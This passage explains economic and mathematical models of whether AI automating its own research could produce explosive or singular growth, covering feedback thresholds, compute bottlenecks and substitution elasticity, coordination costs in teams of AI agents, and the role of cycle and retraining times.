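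Growth like this can occur even when the returns ratio, r, is below 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the stock of chips grows by 10% a year. The extra chips run more AI researchers, which in the long run adds 8 percentage points a year to the growth of software efficiency. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which adds another 6.4 points, then 5.1, and so on. These additions sum to 40 points, so software efficiency grows by 40% a year, four times as fast as the stock of chips.

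So AI could make rapid and steady progress as long as companies kept buying chips at this pace, even if the critics were right about the feedback. The slowdown would begin only when purchases levelled off. If r were 1 or more, the additions would never shrink and their sum would be infinite, which also shows why 1 is the threshold.

AI can also help design better chips, which creates a second loop whose strength adds to that of the first. Suppose that r is 0.8 for software, so progress would slow down with the software loop alone. Suppose also that AI does a tenth of the work of chip research and a fixed number of people do the rest. If 1% more AI labour then adds 0.1% to chip research effort, a returns ratio of 5 for chips contributes 0.5. The total is 1.3, so progress accelerates.

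### The threshold for a whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out a general condition of this kind. Their model has several sectors, each with its own diminishing returns, and research in one can raise productivity in others. This creates technological feedback between fields of research, as in the example of software and chips. There is also economic feedback, because AI raises output and people invest part of the extra output in more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns.

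The economic loop already exists today, because factories produce goods that pay for more factories. It doesn't cause explosive growth, because each added machine is worth less when there is nobody to operate it. AI changes this to the extent that it can do the workers' tasks, because investment then buys labour as well as machines. According to the column, growth is explosive if a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

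The condition depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how strongly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks AI does. Davidson and colleagues use estimates of research returns from Bloom and colleagues and from Anson Ho and colleagues to calculate that growth would become explosive if AI did just 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much toward meeting the condition as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

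Each additional step of automation also raises growth by more than the last. According to the column, 8% automation doubles long-run growth, and another five percentage points make it explosive. The reason is the same as in the example of the growing chip stock. If each gain produces a further gain half its size, growth doubles, and if the further gain is nine-tenths the size, growth rises tenfold.

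These results weaken one version of the slowdown argument. If r is below 1 for software, there can be no software intelligence explosion while it stays below 1, but AI progress could still accelerate through chips and investment. This acceleration would not be self-sustaining in the sense defined earlier, because it needs a growing stock of hardware. It would also depend on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations.

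The 13% figure is a threshold for an explosion and does not indicate when one would come. Davidson and colleagues write that just above the threshold, an explosion might take many decades. In one simple simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

Both the threshold and the simulation leave out bottlenecks by assuming that a plentiful supply of the tasks AI can do makes up for slow growth in the tasks only people can do. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. If bottlenecks exist, each addition of AI labour raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, and growth driven by AI trails off. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth is still possible in that case if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

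## Tasks, experiments and coordination that AI cannot speed up

A bottleneck can cancel most of the benefit of very fast AI. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does half of the work 100 times faster but can't speed up the other half. The project now takes 50.5 days, which is only 1.98 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, which is twice as fast.

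The unchanged half used to take half of the time and now takes 99% of it. Making AI faster still would therefore achieve almost nothing, while extending it to more of the work would help a lot:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole if AI is 100 times faster | Speed if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
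| 100% | 100 times | no limit |

Cunningham and colleagues' list of possible bottlenecks in AI research includes a shortage of good data, the computing power that experiments need, and human judgement, which AI may lack. Reviews, release procedures and the time it takes to train a model can also delay research.

### How easily one input can replace another

The calculation assumes that a project always needs the same amount of slow work. But a laboratory with plenty of AI labour and few chips might plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them. The *substitution elasticity*, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace computing power with research labour, or the reverse. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. A laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions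 when σ is 0 and can readily replace either with the other when σ is very large.

Economists usually put σ into a formula for research effort, F, that combines computing power K with labour L. If both inputs matter equally at the start, the formula is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula is undefined at σ = 1, where F is instead √(KL). In the next table, computing power stays at its starting level and only labour increases.

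| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same 1.98 as the research project. When σ is below 1, the inputs are *complements* and the scarce one sets a ceiling, while above 1 they are *substitutes* and more labour can always make up for a lack of chips. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, from 5.7 at σ = 0.71 to 32 at 0.83 and about 1,000 at 0.91.

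### Why the last tasks matter most

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to the whole economy, starting from what economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory worker now makes far more goods in an hour, so haircuts have become more expensive compared with goods. People can't easily do without haircuts, so they spend a growing share of their money on them. If they could easily do without them, they would buy fewer and the trade would shrink to nothing.

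Automation has the same effect when tasks are complements. Machines make the automated tasks cheap and plentiful, so growth is limited by the remaining tasks or, in the words of Aghion and colleagues, by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". According to an essay on the publishing site BBVA OpenMind, this is how their model reconciles AI with steady long-run growth. The model can also account for the fairly constant share of income that goes to the owners of machines, since automated tasks become more numerous but also cheaper.

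Full automation removes this bottleneck, because no task is left that only people can do. In the first table, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the speed when AI is 100 times faster, and removes the limit when AI is infinitely fast. The benefit of automation may therefore look disappointing for a long time and then grow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with showing when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode.

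Automating everything that researchers do isn't enough for a software intelligence explosion, though. Researchers also run experiments, which need chips, and in such an explosion the stock of chips is fixed by definition. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models.

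### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ changes the condition for an explosion. They replaced the number of researchers in Jones's equation with the combined effort F, and assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does while computing power stays fixed. In the terms used so far, with λ for the benefit of parallel research and β for research difficulty, their conditions are:

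| σ | Condition for explosive growth | If λ = 0.6 and both inputs matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | β below λ | β below 0.6 |
| Exactly 1 | β below λ times the weight of labour | β below 0.3 |
| Below 1 | β below 0 | β below 0 |

The first row is the earlier condition that the returns ratio, λ/β, exceeds 1. In the last row, research effort has an upper limit, so growth can explode only if improvements become easier to find as software advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

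These conditions describe long-run growth, but a limited acceleration is possible even when σ is below 1. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.2, σ = 0.83 and both inputs equally important at the start, a 1% increase in AI labour initially raises research effort by 0.5%, which is enough for progress to accelerate. The effect weakens as AI labour grows, and acceleration ends once AI labour has increased 32-fold.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu compared each AI company's computing power per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when chips get cheaper, σ is high. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu report 27 yearly observations, although these periods add up to only 25.

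They did this with two models and got opposite answers.

| Model | Inputs | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | computing power and staff | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Frontier experiments | experiments near the size of the largest models, and staff | −0.10 | 0.18 |

A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, more AI researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more large experiments. When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for errors in their data, the uncertainty roughly doubled in both rows.

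The same purchases can support both answers because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If each researcher had needed a fixed amount, that share would have fallen, so in the baseline model the companies must have been replacing labour with computing power. But their largest AI models also grew, so an experiment near that size needed more and more computing power, and its price rose faster than wages. In the frontier model, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good replacement for it.

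Both estimates depend on rough data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for the same company and year, nine to one in favour of experiments, although the two sources may define experiments differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a particular problem for the frontier model because it fixes the number of large experiments in every company and year. That number therefore cannot respond to prices, and the estimate of σ depends entirely on changes in staff numbers.

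The baseline estimate of 2.58 also depends on the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, if the price of computing power is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar in all the variants, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, which makes the inputs complements. That might matter less in practice, because a value of 0.89 would still allow research effort to grow about 300-fold if the inputs were equally important.

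They have better data for the baseline model. But if that model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed σ, and it changed it completely. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings "inconclusive", and that seems fair. The study is more useful for raising the question of whether AI researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models.

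### Smaller, fewer and better experiments

Several months earlier, Tom Davidson had argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of computing power would probably not stop an explosion early on. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited a study of American factories that put σ between labour and machinery at 0.7. They thought a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

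Davidson calculates from the factory figure that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as now. Other economic estimates give limits between 2 and 100 times the current speed. He thinks any limit below 10 is implausible because AI research has many more uses for extra labour than a washing machine factory does. Unlimited AI labour could improve every part of the software, stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones and think of better ideas to test.

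He also doubts that the factory studies apply. They typically cover workplaces where the ratio of labour to machinery varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI labour might grow a millionfold. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ, presumably because businesses need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks. The studies also count workers without measuring their ability. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern gains in researchers' ability, which self-improving AI would bring.

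Davidson also replies that research needs experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both grow. If they grow at the same rate, neither becomes scarce, so σ no longer matters and the condition is again that β is below λ.

This reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase what computing power can achieve in experiments and in training by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. A company could avoid this limit for a while by making its models cheaper instead of larger. It would then get more AI researchers, but not necessarily more capable ones.

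Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that frontier-sized experiments are essential. First, researchers may be able to predict what will happen in a large model from small ones. Second, the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it hadn't.

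In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in very small models. This supports the idea that good experimental design can replace scale, although some improvements show up only in large models. The second answer is weaker because the same experiments show that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of training runs. Measured progress could therefore have stayed fast even if large experiments had become scarce and new discoveries had slowed.

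AI companies keep buying chips, which is another reason to doubt a low σ between labour and raw computing power. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so a low σ also caps what more chips can achieve with a given staff. The companies' computing power has grown much faster than their staff, so if σ were low, they should by now gain little from buying more. This objection doesn't apply to the frontier model, in which larger training runs use up the extra chips and the number of experiments hardly changes.

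Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, effort could still rise about 30-fold before reaching its ceiling. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He calls the note rough and the numbers tentative, and they are based more on judgement than measurement.

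### Adding researchers to a project

Even with all the chips and experiments they need, a thousand AI researchers might not work a thousand times as fast as one. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which software managers know as Brooks's law. Newcomers take colleagues away from their work to learn the project, and everyone has more people to keep informed. The number of possible one-on-one conversations grows like the number of pairs of parts in a design, from 45 among ten people to 190 among twenty.

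Brooks's law is also a reason to doubt that λ, the parallel-research parameter, stays the same as a team grows. If each member of a team loses 1% of their working time for every colleague, ten people do the work of 9.1, twenty do the work of 16.2, forty do the work of 24.4 and eighty do the work of only 16.8. The first of these doublings corresponds to a λ of 0.83 and the second to 0.59. The third corresponds to about −0.5, which means that the extra researchers reduce the team's total output.

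Organisations avoid this by splitting projects into parts that small groups can work on separately, as designers do with modules, so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else. A value of λ estimated from whole industries, with many separate companies and projects, can therefore be much higher than one estimated from a single crowded project. Groups within a project still have to coordinate to make their parts fit together.

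AI systems should avoid some of these problems. Copies of one model share parameters, so a new copy needs no training, and it can start with the full text of what another copy has read and done. This removes much of the delay that newcomers cause. But once the copies work on different things, they know different things and have to exchange messages, as people do. They can also read only a limited amount of text at a time, so they have to shorten what they pass on and may leave out something important.

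Sharing parameters also causes a problem that human teams have to a lesser degree, because identical researchers tend to have identical ideas. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this by putting the same questions to teams of up to 30 copies of a language model. The copies answered separately and then revised their answers twice after seeing what the others had written. To find out how many independent opinions such a team is worth, Bertalanič and Fortuna used a formula from survey statistics:

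effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

N is the number of copies and c measures how strongly their answers agree. If c stays the same as the team grows, the effective size can never exceed 1/c. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, c ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 depending on the set of questions, so even an unlimited number of debating copies would be equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.8 independent ones.

On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that reconsidered their own answers without debating were equivalent to about six, so the debate itself removed much of the variety. On multiple-choice questions, there was little variety to begin with. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling.

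These were mostly small models answering questions with one correct answer, where agreement can just mean that all the answers are correct. Thirty copies working on thirty different experiments would not duplicate each other like this. The result matters more for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where a thousand copies might all favour the same few ideas.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

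Researchers have begun to test how well teams of AI *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, perform as the teams grow. In the largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget.

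On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the average hides enormous differences:

| Type of task | Teams compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% better |
| Software engineering | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis could be divided among agents, with one studying regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third looking at business operations. The planning tasks, by contrast, had to be done step by step. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and spent its budget on messages. Coordination increased computation by 58% to 515%, depending on how the team was organised. Teams also tended to do worse than a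 single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone.

The study is limited evidence about λ. Kim and colleagues kept budgets equal, so they tested whether it helps to divide a given amount of AI labour among several agents, whereas λ describes what happens when the total amount grows. The teams also had at most four agents. Each combination attempted only 20 of the software tasks, which are the tasks most like AI research, so the small losses there could be due to chance.

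*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. The paper attributes the fall to coordination. But these percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the fall may be only four questions. In philosophy, accuracy reached 98% with both four and six agents.

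*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased the number of agents from ten to twenty in a setting where agents gave up nothing by helping one another. Efficiency per agent dropped from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini. Total output generally still increased for the more competent models, which would mean that λ was between 0 and 1. Models that cooperated poorly could break down completely in larger groups.

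Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested Brooks's idea directly. They had between one and 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens, the pieces of text that the models processed. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. They interpret this as the most efficient team size, but an agent can also use few tokens because it has little to do. The project's total rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. This part of the study doesn't measure how good the applications were or how quickly the agents finished them.

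Wu and colleagues then tried a structure that Brooks had recommended for programmers, in which specialists work mainly through one coordinator. If all messages went through the coordinator, 32 agents would need 31 links instead of 496. The quality of the work was comparable to that of agents organised in other ways, and they used a similar number of tokens, but the work took longer. That is a serious drawback for speeding up research, since a coordinator who has to deal with everything can become a bottleneck.

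None of these experiments measured λ for AI research, and none included anywhere near the thousands or millions of AI researchers that an intelligence explosion would involve. They do show that coordination has overhead even among copies of one model. But as Ord pointed out, AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better under every form of organisation, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A λ estimated from the number of researchers doesn't include gains in intelligence, so it may be too pessimistic about AI.

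## How long each round of improvement takes

Discoveries by AI researchers speed up research only once they are built into a working system, and that takes time no matter how many researchers a company has. Whether AI progress could become singular depends largely on how short that delay can get.

Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they make faster. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

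The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. The cost of computing had been halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that it would halve every two years once artificial talent in computer science matched human talent. If the yearly AI budget could buy the research capacity of all human computer scientists at the starting price, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations fail, but he still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years.

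His model assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of research. The eighteenfold rise in research effort on real chips between 1971 and 2014 suggests that each doubling took about 15% more than the last. Including this increase makes little difference to the result. In Ord's version, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and speed would become infinite after 4.7 years instead of four.

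A fixed delay matters much more. Suppose each new generation of chips also takes six months to manufacture, however fast the researchers think. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months, and so on, but never less than six months. Speed never becomes infinite, and a millionfold increase takes 14 years instead of four.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the smallest improvement that would still produce a singularity. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He admitted that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computing. When he weakened the assumption, he still got a singularity, which disappeared only when speed rose in proportion to knowledge.

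The same result holds for generations of machines. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of research and the first takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and so on. The total grows without limit, so speed grows only exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and the total approaches about 3.3 years. Speed becomes infinite by then, even though the percentage gains shrink. The tenth generation is only 23% faster than the ninth. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, these two cases correspond to β = 1 and β = 0.5, so Moravec had found the same threshold by a different method.

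The programmer Hal Finney objected to this reasoning in a mailing-list discussion, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He expected diminishing returns, along with "friction" from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant thought the more serious problem was that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

### Progress that comes in rounds

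In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, feedback is instantaneous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next one. Ord points out that real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well enough. In AI development, a step could last months or years.

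Suppose A starts at 1 and each round of improvement adds A². In the smooth version, where p = 2, A becomes infinite at time 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1, and then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but A stays finite because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A fixed cycle time therefore rules out singular growth, however large the gain per round. The same holds if the cycle time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

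Ord works out what singular growth would require. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to A. His theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord names it after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. The second means that A eventually passes every finite level. Both are necessary, because A can't pass every level in a finite time if the rounds take forever or if their gains add up to a limited amount. Together they are also sufficient, since all the rounds finish by a certain date and by then A has passed every finite level.

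Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Here are two loops that both start at A = 1:

| | Large gains | Small gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the nth round | 1/n | 1/2ⁿ |
| Effect of the nth round | multiplies A by 2^A | adds 1/n to A |
| A after four rounds | a number with 620 digits | 3.1 |
| Time for infinitely many rounds | infinite | 1 |
| Singular growth? | no | yes |

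Ord's own example of a loop with small gains is even closer to the border between a finite and an infinite total. Its nth round lasts 1/n^1.01, barely less than 1/n, but the rounds add up to about 101 instead of infinity.

Singular growth isn't necessarily more dramatic in practice. If time is measured in years, the loop with large gains passes any level that could matter within about two years. The loop with small gains reaches only 6.2 after 100 rounds, and its next round would have to take less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. The theorem is more useful for ruling out models that can't hold at every level than for identifying which kind of progress to worry about.

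Cycle time also affects what we should measure. Forecasters often measure how long AI takes to double on some scale. In the example where each one-year round adds A², the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to about 8, 4 and 2 months in the next three, and continues towards zero. But growth never reaches a singularity, because the cycle time stays at one year. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for the two main stages of training.

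### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord suggests how growth proportional to A log A, the earlier example of acceleration without a singularity, could come about. Here A is the number of AI researchers. If each benefits slightly from the others' discoveries, so that each one's contribution is proportional to log A, the speed of progress is proportional to A log A.

With a constant of 1, A takes about 0.69 units of time to rise from 10 to 100, and the same time again to rise from 100 to 10,000 and from 10,000 to 100 million. Each of these steps squares A. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many steps of equal length, so A never becomes infinite. If the speed of progress is A(log A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity. Moravec (2003) had already found both kinds of growth with very similar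 formulas in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. According to Ord, Kurzweil also thought the version without a singularity more plausible, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

In a smooth growth equation, super-exponential growth without a singularity is a narrow exception. If work is even slightly duplicated, or ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth that would have followed A log A can become slower than exponential. But when progress comes in rounds, Ord regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case. It happens whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to A and the cycle time can't fall to zero.

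### When rounds cannot get any shorter

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement must take. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training stage takes months. An AI agent might need only seconds to rewrite the surrounding software that handles its instructions and tools. But this software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

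The path that Ord finds plausible, from human speed to machine speed and then to a plateau, has four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Growth in this phase is super-exponential.
3. Research is fully automatic and rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
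4. AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

For example, suppose that each round makes AI 20% better. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last until rounds reach a minimum of one month. After about nine years, AI is 80 times as good as at the start, and from then on it improves ninefold every year. At ten years, it is about 400 times as good as at the start. Without the minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into exactly ten years, and AI's level would then be infinite.

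Measurements from the first nine years would fit the singular curve perfectly. Ord therefore thinks nobody can use returns from a limited period to confirm or rule out an explosion without already knowing the shape of the whole curve. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it also matters whether that elasticity is rising or falling and how much shorter the rounds could still become.

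The ceiling in the fourth phase might be far below perfect intelligence. Ord suggests it could come from limits on what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or from training data that leave out a lot of human knowledge, especially what people never put into words. He adds that a system might start "straining under the growing size or complexity", which could stop it improving before it came close to any optimal design.

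The critics' strongest argument is that growing difficulty could stop progress altogether, which goes further than a high β. In Jones's equation, research difficulty can keep slowing progress but never stop it. Ord regards this as a by-product of using a simple power of A, and shows that subtracting a second term can produce a ceiling. If dA/dt = A − A²/1,000, the second term cuts the speed of progress by 1% when A is 10, by half when A is 500, and to zero when A is 1,000. Ord does not estimate where complexity would impose such a ceiling on real AI.

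### Retraining each new model

The most obvious delay today is training, which takes about three months for a leading AI model. Researchers who find a better method have to wait before a new model can benefit from it. Tom Davidson examines how much this delay matters in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note whose conclusions he calls tentative.

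He starts with a software intelligence explosion in which retraining takes no time. His central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the growth equation, five doublings correspond to p = 1.2.

If retraining does take time, the whole cycle takes half as long only when research and training both do. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time. A sixth can halve the training time, if the company uses it to train an equally capable model with half the computation instead of a better model with the same computation. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and p falls to about 1.17. By this reasoning, retraining can slow an acceleration but can't turn it into a slowdown. It makes more difference to an extreme explosion,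 where the pace would double after two doublings of efficiency instead of one.

This result depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't spread training over enough chips at once. Ord makes a similar point about a related analysis by Davidson and Daniel Eth, arguing that training times would eventually hit a minimum and singular growth would then end. So retraining may not prevent an acceleration from starting, but it could limit how far it goes.

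Davidson's simulations give longer delays. They begin when AI can do all AI research and software efficiency is doubling roughly every month, about ten times the rate at the time he wrote. The table shows how many months efficiency takes to reach infinity in the simulations, although Davidson expects some other limit to stop the growth before then.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
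|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long in the simulations, but only about 20% longer in the theoretical argument. The theory assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The simulations assume that research suddenly becomes ten times as fast, when the last training run still took one or three months. The more abruptly AI takes over research, the more retraining slows the explosion.

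The simulations use half of the computing power to keep training the existing model and half to search for better methods. The delay could be longer if every model had to be retrained from scratch. It could also be shorter, because the retraining scenarios leave out improvements that don't need another long training run, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model.

### A model with losses along the way

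A discovery can also get lost on its way into the next system. It may fail a test, wait for a reviewer, or turn out not to work together with other changes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines such losses with the cycle time and the growing difficulty of research. His central quantity resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of people each patient infects:

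R = χa/h

- a is the gain, meaning how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing were lost.
- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- h is how quickly further improvement gets harder. (Burtsev writes σ where h stands here.)

If a laboratory makes an unexpected small improvement, its effect grows from one round to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and A is software efficiency, a corresponds to λ and h to β, so R is the returns ratio r multiplied by χ. With r = 1.2, for example, losing a quarter of the gains (χ = 0.75) gives R = 0.9, and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Large losses during integration can therefore prevent an explosion even when the returns to research are high enough for one. A company could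 also raise R above 1 by improving its testing and review, without a more capable AI.

The cycle time, which Burtsev calls τ, affects how quickly an improvement's effect can grow, although it doesn't appear in R. If R = 1.5 and a round takes six months, the effect can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. More chips or researchers can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a higher R or shorter rounds can raise it.

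When R is just above the threshold of 1, growth may be too slow to notice. For example, if R is 1.2, rounds take six months, and rising difficulty alone would make the effect of an improvement fade by about 20% a year, the effect grows by less than 4% a year under Burtsev's equation. A company can also progress fast with R below 1 if it hires many people and buys many chips. Burtsev concludes that one can't tell from the speed of progress whether the feedback sustains itself.

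Several companies together can cross the threshold of R = 1 even if none of them does so alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Each company has an R of 0.7 by itself, but their combined R is 1.2.

Burtsev also assumes that each general approach to AI has a limit, and that h rises towards infinity as AI nears it. R must then eventually fall below 1, which ends the acceleration. A new approach might move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

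He simulated this with six-month rounds. Human-level AI is halfway to the limit, and superintelligence is 80% of the way. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match a survey of experts.

| Gain, a | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
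| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 15, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less than one six-month round, because progress is already so fast by then. A fixed cycle time therefore prevents infinite growth but still allows a huge jump within a single round.

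Burtsev chose the values behind these dates to produce different kinds of outcome, so the dates aren't forecasts. He says that no direct measurements exist for the gain, for how the losses change as AI improves, or for how quickly research gets harder. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure.

### Speed without an explosion

Ord's analysis makes singular growth look less likely, but he warns against concluding that self-improving AI would be safe or develop at a manageable pace. He thinks a constant tenfold speed-up could bring many of the same dangers.

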